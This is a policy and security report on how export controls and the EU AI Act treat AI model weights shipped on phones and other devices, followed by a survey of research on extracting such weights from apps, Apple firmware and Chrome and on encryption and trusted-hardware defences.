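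None of these laws specifies how strong a defence must be. The usual scale for measuring this comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation. They examined 38 ways of stealing weights and defined five security levels, each by the attackers that a holder at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical resources of the attack |
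|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

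The scale has no legal force, but developers use it. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends RAND levels for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues considered SL5, the top level, out of reach. The main development since then is that a group of specialists called the SL5 Task Force has been working out what a data centre would need to achieve it.

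An $800 phone with the weights stored on it is within even the amateur attacker's budget, and the buyer can work on it at home with no guards and no deadline. If the file is unencrypted in an ordinary folder, the device does not reach SL1. Encryption and protected hardware can make an attack harder, but the attacker can practise on one phone after another, and breaking into just one gives them the same weights that every other customer has.

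Nevo and colleagues also recommend that developers keep all copies of their weights on a few closely monitored systems and give fewer people access. A company that installs a model on every phone it sells does the opposite. If the model is small and no better than free alternatives, the company may lose only some commercial advantage.

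## How do rules outside the United States treat weights shipped in products?

No other major control list has an entry specifically for AI model weights. The European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan base their lists largely on the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose list covers advanced computers and hacking tools but not general-purpose trained models. China restricts exports of some AI technology, including speech recognition, but its rules do not mention weights. A manufacturer in any of these places can usually export a phone without a licence for the model on it, although sanctions and rules on weapons uses still apply.

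The EU's AI Act regulates the supply of general-purpose models inside the EU, not their export. An ordinary AI model on a phone is far below the Act's threshold for the most capable models, but it is probably large enough for the Act's basic duties to apply. Apple is preparing separate AI features for iPhones in China much more because of Chinese AI rules than because of export law.

### What the control lists cover

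The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries, including Russia but not China, on which arms and dual-use items to control. Its control list has legal force in a country only once that country writes it into national law. The Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025), an export-control bulletin from the University of Liège, records a new edition of the list on 5 December 2025.

Every member must agree to a change. According to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the European Commission cited reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies. EU member states now get around this by committing to controls outside the consensus process, and the Commission then adds those controls to the EU list. It used this route in 2025 for quantum computers and very powerful chips, and in 2026 for more chips and chipmaking equipment. It could add model weights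 the same way but has not.

The EU list is Annex I to the Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821). The version in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (European Commission, 2025) controls software and technology for certain computers and for "intrusion software", which secretly extracts data from a device or takes control of it. In the computing category, the word "weights" appears only in a note on neural computers, meaning hardware that can change the strength of its own connections. A phone that runs a model from a file is not such a computer. A new annex replaced this version on 20 November 2026. It mainly extends controls on chips and chipmaking tools, and National Law Review's detailed account of the changes includes nothing on AI models.

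A specialised model could still match an existing entry, such as the one for software "specially designed or modified" to generate or deliver intrusion software. That entry could cover a model fine-tuned solely to write intrusion software, but a general coding assistant that can also find security flaws is hard to describe as specially designed for that purpose.

The chip in a device is more likely to be controlled than the model. The EU scores a chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation, and controls chips that score 6,000 or more. A phone chip that performs 50 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 400. A computer for a car or robot could come much closer to the threshold. The 2026 update added a band starting at 1,600, but only for chips designed for data centres.

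EU member states can also keep their own lists, and other members may then require licences for the same items. The latest compilation contains lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. According to the summary in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026), they cover items such as chips, chipmaking equipment, quantum computers and surveillance systems, but not AI models.

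The British list has the same structure as the EU list and much of the same wording, because the UK kept the EU rules when it left, but it also has some entries of its own. The UK government's *NTE 2025/13* (2025) describes the latest changes to the dual-use part as routine technical updates from the international regimes. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) notes that the EU's Dual-Use Regulation still applies in Northern Ireland, so a company shipping from both Belfast and London has to check two sets of rules.

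Japan controls goods under one order and technology and programs under another. Weights would come under the second unless they were part of a listed product. Japan has added its own controls on chips and quantum computers in recent years, but these do not cover trained models.

### China's catalogue

China controls exports through a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence, and a separate list of dual-use items. In 2020 the government added several AI technologies to the restricted part of the catalogue, including speech recognition, speech synthesis and personalised recommendations based on data analysis. The July 2025 revision kept these entries.

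These entries come closer to covering model weights than anything on the European lists. A Chinese company could well need permission to license its speech recognition technology to a foreign car maker if it handed over the trained model and the means to develop it further. Selling a finished phone with a voice assistant is less likely to need permission, because the regulations cover technology transferred through deals such as licences, patent sales and technical services. Chinese manufacturers sell such phones around the world, and Chinese developers publish the weights of leading language models for anyone to download, so the authorities evidently do not treat all such distribution as a restricted export.

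The dual-use rules can also apply outside China. On 24 July 2026 the commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use items to 14 European companies and institutions, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall. According to the Brazilian report *China amplia restrições a entidades da UE e expande controle de exportação* (2026), people and organisations abroad are also barred from passing Chinese-origin dual-use items to these 14. If China put weights on the dual-use list, a European distributor of Chinese robots might have to check its customers against Chinese lists.

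### Downloads, free software and shop sales

Countries that don't currently list model weights could add them later. Existing rules would then treat a listed model differently from country to country, because they differ in what counts as an electronic transfer and in which widely available software they exempt.

| Rules | Electronic transfer | Public domain | Software sold to the general public |
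|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar | Left to national law | Exempt | Exempt, except for encryption and other information security |
| EU | Export if someone sends software or technology outside the EU, or makes it available online to people there | Exempt | Exempt, except for encryption and other information security |
| UK | Much the same, for destinations outside the UK | Exempt | Same as the EU |
| Japan | Controls cover listed technology and programs sent abroad by any means | Exempt, including the act of publishing | Exempt if users can install it without the supplier's help |
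| China (technology catalogue) | Controls cover transfers of listed technology out of China | No general exemption in the regulations | No general exemption in the regulations |

The EU's wording on downloads is broader than the general US definition of an export. Under the Dual-Use Regulation, making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU is an export. A company that puts a controlled file on a server in Ireland for customers in Brazil might therefore need a licence before anyone downloads it. Moving the file from Ireland to France would not be an export, and most listed items can move within the EU without a licence.

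The regulation also treats travellers who carry dual-use items in their baggage as exporters. But it has no general equivalent of the US rules on reexports and in-country transfers. Once a phone has lawfully left the EU, Brazilian law normally governs a second-hand sale in Brazil, unless a licence condition or a sanction restricts the sale.

"In the public domain" means roughly what "published" means in US law, so freely redistributable weights qualify, but the weights of a closed model whose terms forbid copying probably do not.

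The exemption for shop-bought software has no counterpart in the former US entry for weights, and could make a large difference to closed models on phones. Under the European Commission's list, software is exempt if two conditions are met:

1. Shops sell it from stock, without restriction, over the counter or by post, telephone or online order.
2. The user can install it without substantial further help from the supplier.

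A paid app with a built-in model fits the exemption well. A model that comes with the phone or downloads automatically is a less clear case, because nobody buys it separately and the user installs nothing. The exemption's purpose still applies, since a government cannot realistically track software that any shop customer can get. Restricting the model by country or account could weaken the maker's claim to the exemption, because the software would then be available only to some customers.

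### Software or technology, again

The exemption for retail sales covers software but not technology, although technology in the public domain is exempt. If the EU copied the US approach and listed weights as technology, closed models on phones would stay controlled no matter how many people had them. If it listed them as software, many of those models would be exempt from the start, unless the control entry overrode the exemption.

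The EU defines the two terms much as the US does and leaves much the same gap. Its examples of technical data include models, algorithms and tables, but technology must be necessary for particular goods, and a language model's weights are not obviously necessary for any. The US definition of technology is slightly wider because it refers to items, which include software, rather than goods.

The European Commission's list exempts the minimum technology needed to install, operate, maintain or repair goods that are uncontrolled or already authorised for export. The maker of a humanoid robot could invoke this exemption for the weights of the movement network, which are arguably necessary to use the robot because it cannot walk without them. However, technology that is essential to a controlled product stays controlled even when somebody uses it in an uncontrolled one. A phone maker has a weaker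 argument, since the phone still makes calls if the owner deletes the model.

Another note stops exporters from hiding a controlled component inside an uncontrolled product. It applies if the component is the product's principal element and someone could feasibly remove it or use it for another purpose. Officials weigh quantity, value and the know-how involved. A text summariser is unlikely to be the principal element of an $800 phone. A valuable model could be the principal element of a plain box sold mainly to deliver it, if weights count as a component at all.

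Under Article 4 of the Dual-Use Regulation, an exporter can also need a licence for an unlisted item if it is intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. This requirement normally applies when the authorities notify the exporter or the exporter is aware of the intended use. A notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) shows that Belgium's Flemish and Walloon regions also require a licence when the exporter has grounds for suspicion. A drone maker in Antwerp that receives a suspicious order for a navigation model may therefore have to apply earlier than a competitor elsewhere in the EU.

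### Placing a model on the EU market

The AI Act applies when a model reaches customers in the EU. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, paid or free, for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, lists ways of doing this, including programming interfaces, direct downloads and physical copies. A company that builds its own model into its own product also places the model on the market if the product goes on sale in the EU.

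Keeping the weights on a server usually avoids a control on exporting weights, but it does not avoid the AI Act. A European company that sold a model only in Brazil would be exporting it without placing it on the EU market. A tourist who brings a phone containing a model to Paris is not doing anything the Act regulates, because the tourist is not supplying the model commercially.

The EU AI Act does not require anyone to vet buyers or apply for a licence to sell a model. The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these duties unless they pose systemic risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital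 Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that the duties for general-purpose models still apply.

Even a model small enough to run on a phone can fall under these duties. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission set an indicative threshold of 10^23 training operations for a model that can generate text, speech, images or video. Training the 3-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10^23 operations, nearly three times the threshold. The model could still fall outside the definition if it can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, but one that can summarise, rewrite and answer questions would be hard to exclude.

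The same model is far below the threshold of 10^25 operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk and adds duties on risk assessment and security. The Act counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data but, unlike the former US entry, does not expressly count the computing used to train the model that generated the data. A small model distilled from a very large one is therefore less likely to reach the threshold.

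### Who is the provider when a device maker uses someone else's model?

A model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. A phone maker that builds another company's model into its phones is usually the provider of the finished AI system, not the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the phone maker can become the model's provider if it retrains the model heavily or if the developer has kept the model out of Europe.

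| What the device maker does | Likely provider of the model |
|---|---|
| Builds in its own model | Device maker |
| Builds in another company's model unchanged | The company that developed it |
| Builds in a model whose developer has clearly excluded the EU market | Device maker |
| Modifies a model using up to a third of its original training compute | Original developer |
| Modifies a model using more than a third | Device maker, for the modified model |
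| Distils a new model from another company's | Probably the device maker |

Ordinary customisation falls far below the one-third limit. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the limit is 9 × 10^22 operations, enough to retrain the whole model on 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens would take one five-thousandth of that. If the device maker can neither find out nor estimate how much computing the original developer used, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10^23 operations instead for a model without systemic risk, which would still allow retraining on almost 1.9 trillion tokens.

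A device maker that crosses the limit must document only its own changes, not the original training, which it may know little about. Distillation does not fit the rule well because the new model contains none of the old one's weights. The natural reading is that the company training the new model is its provider if the model is general-purpose. On that reading, Apple would be the provider of its on-device models even though they learned from Google's Gemini.

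If a developer states that its model is not for the EU, a manufacturer that ships the model there takes over the developer's duties. A company that downloads one of these models, even an open one, for a robot vacuum cleaner and sells the product in Germany could therefore become the model's provider, despite having had no part in training it.

### Apple's separate arrangements for China

Apple's AI features launched on iPhones in the United States in 2024 but have not yet launched in mainland China. They are due there this month with iOS 27.3, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026).

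Apple's plans for China have changed. BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model* described a plan, reported in 2025, only for devices bought in China. Apple would keep its own models on the device, and Alibaba would add a layer to censor their output. In August 2026, PhoneArena's *Apple has trained its own AI model for the Chinese market* cited a Reuters report that Apple had trained a separate model for China with Alibaba's support.

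According to the companies' October announcements, Apple's own models run the system's basic features, such as translation and summaries of emails and notifications, and users can choose to send questions, documents or images to Alibaba's Qwen model. Global Times' *Alibaba, Apple partner to bring Qwen to Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that Apple asks for consent before each transfer. This suggests that Qwen is mainly a remote service and that the weights on the phone are Apple's. Some press accounts call the whole system "Qwen-powered", which doesn't distinguish weights on the phone from a remote service, though the difference matters for export law.

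US export law did not require a separate model for China, since ordinary Chinese customers can generally receive unpublished US weights without a licence. However, ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations while Apple was preparing the launch, and a model distilled from Gemini might have met its definition, depending on figures that neither Apple nor Google has published. BIS had stopped enforcing the entry, and none of the reporting gives it as a reason for the China model.

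Chinese AI rules are a much better explanation for the delay to Apple's AI tools in China. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to follow content rules, and many must file their services with the internet regulator. The regulator put Apple on a list of newly approved providers on 15 July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Apple gets long-awaited approval for Alibaba-powered iPhone AI tools in China*. The industry ministry then cleared Alibaba's models for use on several iPhones in October, as Engadget's *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* reports.

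Earlier in the year, some mainland iPhones running iOS 26.4 briefly offered the AI features by mistake and let their owners download the model. Apple withdrew access and said that an official launch depended on regulatory approval, according to City News Service's *Apple says Chinese mainland iPhone AI rollout not official*. Here too, the obstacle was offering the service to the public in China rather than moving the file across the border.

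Commercial choices decide what the rules leave open. *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) attributes Apple's partnerships with Alibaba and Baidu to China's restrictions on foreign AI, but no published rule required Apple to choose those two companies. The same report says the China version will probably lack Apple's new Siri and its image-making app. Outsiders can't easily tell which omissions the regulators wanted and which result from unfinished work or a partner's limits.

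A feature's late arrival in some countries is weak evidence of export controls. For example, Apple (2026) announced on 8 June 2026 that its new Siri would be delayed on iPhones and iPads in the EU, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

### One phone for every market

Suppose a US manufacturer sells the same phone, containing a distilled 3-billion-parameter model, in Germany, Britain, Japan and China. It currently needs no licence for the weights in an ordinary sale to any of these countries, but it does need to know where each copy is sent from. A download from California to Berlin is a US export, while a download from Dublin to London is an EU export of a file that also remains subject to US law. If the US restricted the model again, the EU's shop exemption would not remove the need for a US licence.

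The manufacturer also needs records for different purposes. Export officials want to know who receives the model and how they will use it. The AI Act requires documentation of how the manufacturer trained it. Chinese regulators care about what it tells the public, so the manufacturer may have to train a different model for China or filter the output there. A single set of weights for all markets is cheaper to test and update, but it would have to satisfy the Chinese content rules everywhere, or the manufacturer would have to forgo sales in China.

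Separate versions create extra work. Apple's *What's new in iOS 27* says outside developers can build their apps on the phone's built-in model, so the same app may behave differently in Shanghai and Munich. The manufacturer also has to decide which version customers get after they move to another country. For Qwen, Apple checks where the customer bought the phone, the device's region setting and the country of the account. These checks can select the right features for most people, but a phone taken from Munich to Shanghai arrives with the German version's weights already in storage.

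## How often have weights been taken off devices?

Nobody knows how often people have taken weights off devices, because someone who copies a file from their own phone or laptop leaves no trace that the developer can see. Researchers have tried to do it themselves and have mostly succeeded. Many models in Android apps had no encryption, and researchers recovered most of the encrypted ones they managed to run. Copies of at least one closed language model from a consumer product, Google's Gemini Nano, have been on a public website since about mid-2024.

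Some successful attempts produce a copy of the weights that runs elsewhere, while others give only partial information, such as the architecture. A person can also train a new model on the original's answers without obtaining any weights (imitation through queries). None of the studies could detect theft by a government agency, which would have more resources than a university laboratory and no reason to publish.

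### Android apps

The best figures come from two surveys of app stores. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun et al., 2020) covered trending and new apps from Google Play and recently updated apps from two Chinese stores. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2025) covered only Google Play, in categories where apps often recognise images, such as medicine and education.

| | Sun and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
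|---|---|---|
| Apps sampled | 46,753 | 63,121 |
| Apps found to contain models | 1,468 | 403 |
| Share without encryption | 41% of those apps | 98% of the models in them |
| Encrypted models that researchers tried to recover | 29 that loaded, out of 82 | 21 |
| Encrypted models recovered | 18 | 19 |

Taking an unencrypted model requires no special access. Anyone can download the app and unpack it, as they would a compressed folder.

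The 41% figure is an average over very different stores. On Google Play, 74% of the apps with models left them unencrypted, compared with 34% in 360 Mobile Assistant, the Chinese store that supplied more than three-quarters of all the apps with models. One reason may be that many Chinese apps use models from specialist suppliers. Among apps with models from SenseTime, a Chinese face-recognition company, more than 79% had encrypted ones. Counting models instead of apps also gives a higher unencrypted share, 4,254 of 6,522, or 65%. (The paper prints 77%, which does not match its own counts.)

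Encryption did not always protect models, because an app has to decrypt its model before running it. Sun and colleagues installed apps on phones they controlled and looked for the decrypted model in memory. They tried 82 protected apps, got a result from 29, and recovered models from 18 of those. That is 62%, although they report 66%. *NeuroDeX* (2025) repeats the 66% as if it applied to all protected apps, but the other 53 gave no result, in many cases because the app first required a local phone number or bank account. The researchers also favoured widely used models. They allowed about two hours per app, so an attacker who spent longer might have recovered more. Because app makers often buy the same model, the 18 recovered models were in use in 347 apps.

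When Huang and colleagues tried the 2020 method on the 21 encrypted models in their later survey, it recovered only a third of them, which suggests that some developers had adopted protections it could not defeat. An improved method recovered 19. Both were laboratory tests on apps under the researchers' control, and 21 models are too few for a precise rate.

The rise in the unencrypted share from 41% to 98% is not good evidence that protection has worsened, because one figure is a share of apps and the other a share of models. Huang and colleagues also looked for only one file format, partly by file name, and would have missed encrypted models with unusual names. The earlier researchers also used a statistical test for encryption.

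Both surveys mainly cover small models. The recovered models that Sun and colleagues list ranged from 60 kB to 20 MB and did jobs such as tracking faces or reading identity cards. Most of the models in the 2025 survey were under 30 MB. A phone's language model can be a hundred times larger. It is often downloaded after the app is installed, in which case a search of app packages would not find it. The 2020 survey found 109 apps that contained software for running models but no model, and left them out of its count.

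Research on protecting language models still relies on the older figures. *TZ-LLM* (2025), which proposes a way to protect them on phones, cites earlier work for the claim that most mobile apps leave their models completely unprotected. In the 2020 survey, that was true of most models but not of most apps.

Sun and colleagues contacted 12 companies, including Google, Facebook and Tencent, and five replied. One had not known that its models could leak. Two said they had no practical way to prevent leaks, and one of those was waiting for better hardware. One company began work on stronger protection after the researchers had recovered its encrypted models.

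### Models built into Apple's devices

Apple includes hundreds of small models in its operating systems, which it distributes as firmware files that anyone can download. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, collected 1,137 model files from six system images, an unlocked iPhone X and a virtual iPhone. Of these, 463 came from the virtual iPhone, on which they had administrator rights after removing Apple's restrictions (a jailbreak). They needed no special access to a device for the firmware.

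They could read the weights in 368 files, about a third. This count is approximate. Some weights passed the test only because every value in the sample was the same, which is seldom true of real weights, but many quantised models fell outside the test and may be readable too. The researchers also converted 155 compiled models into a form that ordinary desktop software could run, but assumed without checking that the results matched those on a real device.

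Apple reuses model files across its products. All 22 of the iPad's standalone model files were identical to the iPhone's, so anyone who obtained one of these files from either product also had the file used on the other.

These models filter text messages, predict battery use and detect Siri's wake word. The separate weights files in the collection add up to about 800 MB, including duplicates from several operating systems. One copy of Apple's 3-billion-parameter language model would take up about 750 MB at 2 bits per weight, so the collection is very unlikely to include it. The study therefore does not show how well Apple protects that model.

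Agyemang and colleagues sent Apple three reports, about a crash and two leaks of internal information. Apple declined all three, saying the problems did not cross a security boundary. None of the reports concerned the readable weights, so Apple's reply does not show how it views that issue. The researchers did not publish any weights.

### Copies of Gemini Nano

The people who copied Gemini Nano published the weights. Around mid-2024, wave-on-discord posted a 1.78 GB file called weights.bin in *gemini-nano* on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. On the accompanying page, *gemini nano extracted from chrome*, the uploader reported that the model loads in MediaPipe, Google's toolkit for running models on devices. The uploader first took it for a base model, which has had no training in following instructions, but later noted that it seemed to have had some.

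Others also posted copies. oongaboongahacker uploaded a file of the same size in *Gemini-Nano*. A third page, *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, names the test version of the browser that the weights came from. SanFengLee later uploaded another copy in *gemini-nano-from-chrome*.

Google does not appear to have confirmed that any of these files are genuine, but the evidence that they are is fairly strong. The name matches the file that Chrome installs, two accounts posted files of the same size, and the uploader got the model to run in Google's software. At 4 bits per weight, a 1.78 GB file would hold about 3.6 billion weights, which is plausible for a browser model.

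Copying the file seems to have required only an ordinary user's access. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* describes finding the current version in a normally hidden folder on the reporter's own Mac. The 2024 copy ran elsewhere, which suggests that Google had not encrypted it to work on only one computer. Google may have changed the format since.

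In May 2026, after users complained about Chrome's unexpected download of weights.bin, Google sent a statement to Android Authority (*Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy*, 2026). The statement dealt with disk space and user choice and did not mention copied weights.

The 2024 file is less than half the size of Chrome's current models. Google says some functions also need an adapter that Chrome downloads alongside the model, so the main weights file alone may not reproduce everything the browser does. Still, anyone could download a closed model that Google meant to deliver only through its own products. It is unclear whether US export law would treat such a leak as publication.

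Where the pages give a source for their copies, it is Chrome, not an Android phone. The closest documented case on Android involves another Google model, the image classifier in SafetyCore, a service that blurs nude pictures in Google Messages. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, found the model unencrypted among the service's downloaded files on a Pixel 6 they controlled. They converted its 8-bit weights back into approximate 32-bit ones and saw no significant difference in behaviour, so quantisation had given no protection. The researchers work for a company that specialises in protecting AI models and has a commercial interest in such findings, but they describe the phone, the software versions and their results in enough detail for others to check. Their result does not show that Gemini Nano on Android is equally exposed.

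### When the copy is incomplete

Finding a model's file is not always enough to use the model. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on phone models, calls stealing one "far from trivial" because developers can use their own encryption methods and unusual file formats. But *NeuroDeX* reports that an automated tool called DeMistify ran 82.73% of the models in a test on mobile apps.

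People who have a model's weights can still lack other parts of the system. Agyemang and colleagues had the weights of the network in Apple's filter for US text messages, but could not find the component that turns a message into the numbers the network expects. They built a substitute, so their test results apply to the network and not to the complete filter on an iPhone.

Withholding a part needed to use a model may only delay an attacker. Sun and colleagues examined a malware detector whose maker had left the model readable but encrypted the description of its inputs, apparently expecting the model to be useless without it. The researchers recovered the description from the running app.

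Other methods reveal a model's architecture but not its weights. In one experiment covered by the *SoK* survey, researchers measured a device's power consumption while it ran known models, then used the patterns to infer the architecture of an unknown one. This takes laboratory equipment and physical access to the device. The architecture is also less valuable than the weights, and an export control limited to weights would not cover it.

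### Imitation through local queries

Someone who cannot get the weights can still train a new model on the original model's answers, a method called distillation, without the developer's consent. The new model may behave differently from the original on questions that person never asked the original.

Developers of remote services have some defences against this. *Deep Learning Model Security* (2024) recommends limiting the number of queries from each user or internet address, adding slight randomness to the answers, and marking the output so that developers can recognise an imitation. They can also check their logs for suspicious patterns.

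A local copy removes most of these defences. *Living off the Local Model* (Lucas, 2026) describes Chrome's built-in model as invisible to network monitoring because it runs entirely on the device. Lucas controlled the model with scripting tools that come with the operating system, to show how an intruder could misuse it. Scripts can also query it automatically. A maker could build a query limit into its software, but without logs it could not tell whether someone had removed the limit or spread the queries over many devices.

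Speed is only a modest obstacle. A phone that generates 20 tokens per second produces about 1.7 million tokens a day, so a hundred phones would take about six days to produce a billion. That is far too few to train a language model from scratch, which can take trillions, but substantial for fine-tuning an existing one.

An imitator may also have a good model to start from. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on closed models fine-tuned from public ones. They assumed the attacker knew the public model and could collect answers amounting to less than 1% of the original training data. The resulting models performed nearly as well as the originals, but the attacker also had full control of the device and could see disguised versions of the weights. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters.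 Gemma 4, which is free to download, would be a similar starting point for imitating Gemini Nano 4.

*MirageNet* (2026), a proposal for protecting models on devices, treats imitation as still possible when protection succeeds. Watermarks may help the developer to recognise an imitation. In their 2025 app study, Huang and colleagues added hidden responses to the models in 327 of the 403 apps. In separate laboratory tests, similar marks survived in models that imitated the marked ones. The developer still has to find the suspect model and be able to query it.

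None of these experiments shows that anyone has imitated a phone's language model in this way outside a laboratory. If someone did, a control on exporting weights would not obviously apply, because they would not be transferring a copy of the original weights.

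## How well do encryption and secure hardware protect weights on a device?

Encryption keeps people from reading a weights file in storage, but the device has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Running the whole model in a protected part of the phone can hide the weights even from someone who has taken over the operating system. One recent prototype does this and increases the time before an answer starts by 5% to 28%. To reduce overhead, other designs protect only part of the model, but researchers have broken many of them. Few designs of either kind are meant to stop an attacker who opens the device and measures its chips.

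### The owner as the adversary

Encryption normally protects a device's owner from other people. Someone who steals a locked phone gets the encrypted data but not the passcode. But the developer of a closed model wants to keep the weights from the owner, who can unlock the phone and change its software.

Homomorphic encryption could, in principle, let a processor compute on weights without ever decrypting them. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, describe it as often too slow for language models that have to answer quickly. Practical designs therefore decrypt or disguise the weights, and they differ in who can access the weights in readable form.

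Owners can also attack a model more easily than outside hackers can. In their 2026 survey of attacks on AI models that run on phones, Huang and colleagues consider attacking a running model practical on one's own device but much harder on someone else's.

### Encrypted files and hardware keys

Encrypting the stored file hides the weights from anyone who copies it or unpacks the app, and decrypting it takes little time. On the development board used for *TZ-LLM*, decrypting an 8 GB model took 0.9 seconds. At that rate, a 1.5 GB phone model would take less than 0.2 seconds. However, encryption does not stop the device's owner from copying the decrypted weights from memory, as researchers did with most of the encrypted app models they managed to run.

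A key bound to hardware adds protection against sharing. The chip uses the key without revealing it to software, so the encrypted file is useless on another phone. The developer can encrypt the model once for all customers and send each phone the file's key, encrypted with that phone's own key. But a hardware key does not prevent someone from copying the decrypted weights from the original phone's memory.

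Huang and colleagues describe a related method, MMGuard, which ties a model to one app by deriving the key from the app's digital signature. It also blocks altered models from running. MMGuard lengthened start-up by 50–69%, or 449 milliseconds on average, and worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps. However, its checks run in the app's own code, which a skilled device owner can modify.

### Proving what the device is running

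With remote attestation, a device proves to the developer what software it is running before it receives the weights. The developer can then refuse a phone with an altered protected environment. Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025), in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, designed such a system around an extension to Arm processors. The extension creates protected virtual machines, which are software computers with their own operating systems, running inside the real one. Delivery works as follows:

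1. The phone downloads a ready-made virtual machine from a third party that both the developer and the owner trust.
2. Trusted firmware starts it and produces a report on its initial contents and on the firmware itself.
3. The virtual machine sends this report to the developer over an encrypted connection.
4. The developer checks the report and sends the weights straight into the virtual machine.

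The phone's ordinary software can send the model questions and receive its answers, but it cannot read the weights. Running a model this way took at most 22% more processor instructions than running it in an unprotected virtual machine. This figure is a rough guide to speed, because no compatible hardware existed and the simulator used instead did not measure time reliably. The largest model tested had 1.1 billion parameters.

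Attestation lets the developer check whether a protected area is present and what software started there. It does not hide anything by itself, and it does not reveal whether the owner has attached a probe to the memory. Anyone who extracts the secret key that signs attestation reports can forge them.

### Running the whole model in a protected area

Most phones have a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor meant to keep code and data secret from the rest of the device. This is usually Arm's TrustZone, which divides the processor into a normal world, with the main operating system and apps, and a secure world that the normal one cannot read. Phone makers use the secure world for small jobs such as managing keys. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that they typically give it only 10 to 32 MB of memory and no access to the phone's AI processor.

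A language model needs far more memory. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 8 GB at 8 bits per weight. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 8.83 GB already in use on a 16 GB phone just after startup, so the phone could not permanently reserve another 8 GB without leaving too little for other software. Reserving memory on demand is slow because TrustZone needs it in long unbroken stretches. In a simple design tested for *TZ-LLM*, preparing the model added 11.6 seconds before it could start processing a prompt. Processing a 512-token prompt without the AI processor then took 164 seconds.

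The *TZ-LLM* prototype avoids most of this delay by loading and decrypting later layers while the processor works on earlier ones. It also lends the AI processor to the secure world. The first token arrived 5.2–28.3% later than with an unprotected model that loaded its weights the same way, and subsequent text was 1.3–4.9% slower.

Wu and colleagues' FlexServe instead lets the ordinary operating system allocate the protected memory but not read it. The first token arrived ten times sooner than in a simple TrustZone design, and other apps kept 97.2% of their normal performance. Both prototypes ran on development boards, not phones. The weights of a 3-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would need less than a fifth of the memory.

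These systems protect weights from apps, malware and an owner who controls the operating system, as long as the secure world has no exploitable flaws. Abdollahi and colleagues note that attackers have found serious flaws in TrustZone. Both prototypes leave physical attacks out of scope. *TZ-LLM* excludes them because TrustZone does not encrypt memory, which means that someone who can read the memory chips directly can read the weights.

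Recent Android phones can also use Protected KVM (pKVM), a small program called a hypervisor that keeps virtual machines separate from the main operating system. Moon and colleagues extended it so that a protected virtual machine could use the AI processor, and tested six small models for images and text. The change in time per answer ranged from −1.4% to +6.1%. One model became slightly faster because the researchers had also reduced how often it had to leave the protected area. Their design stops an attacker who controls Android but not one who tampers with the hardware.

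Google's *Android’s pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software* (2025) announced that the pKVM hypervisor had passed an evaluation against highly skilled and well-funded attackers. Google also said that phone makers would have to use isolation of the same standard for various security functions. The hypervisor's certificate helps a model's developer only if the model runs inside a protected virtual machine. Google's stated aims concern users more than developers. Its *Android’s Agentic Future*, for example, lists pKVM among the technologies that safeguard users' data.

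App developers have been slow to use this kind of protection. Moon and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the existing TrustZone designs had not been adopted in practice. In 2026, Huang and colleagues still found no widely used software for running models in protected hardware. An app developer can't easily provide this protection alone, because it depends on the phone's chips, drivers and operating system.

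### Protecting only part of the model

*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) cites slowdowns of up to 50 times when a whole model runs inside protected hardware, though later systems such as *TZ-LLM* have largely avoided them. To limit the slowdown, researchers usually kept only the most sensitive part of a model in protected hardware and ran the rest on the ordinary graphics processor.

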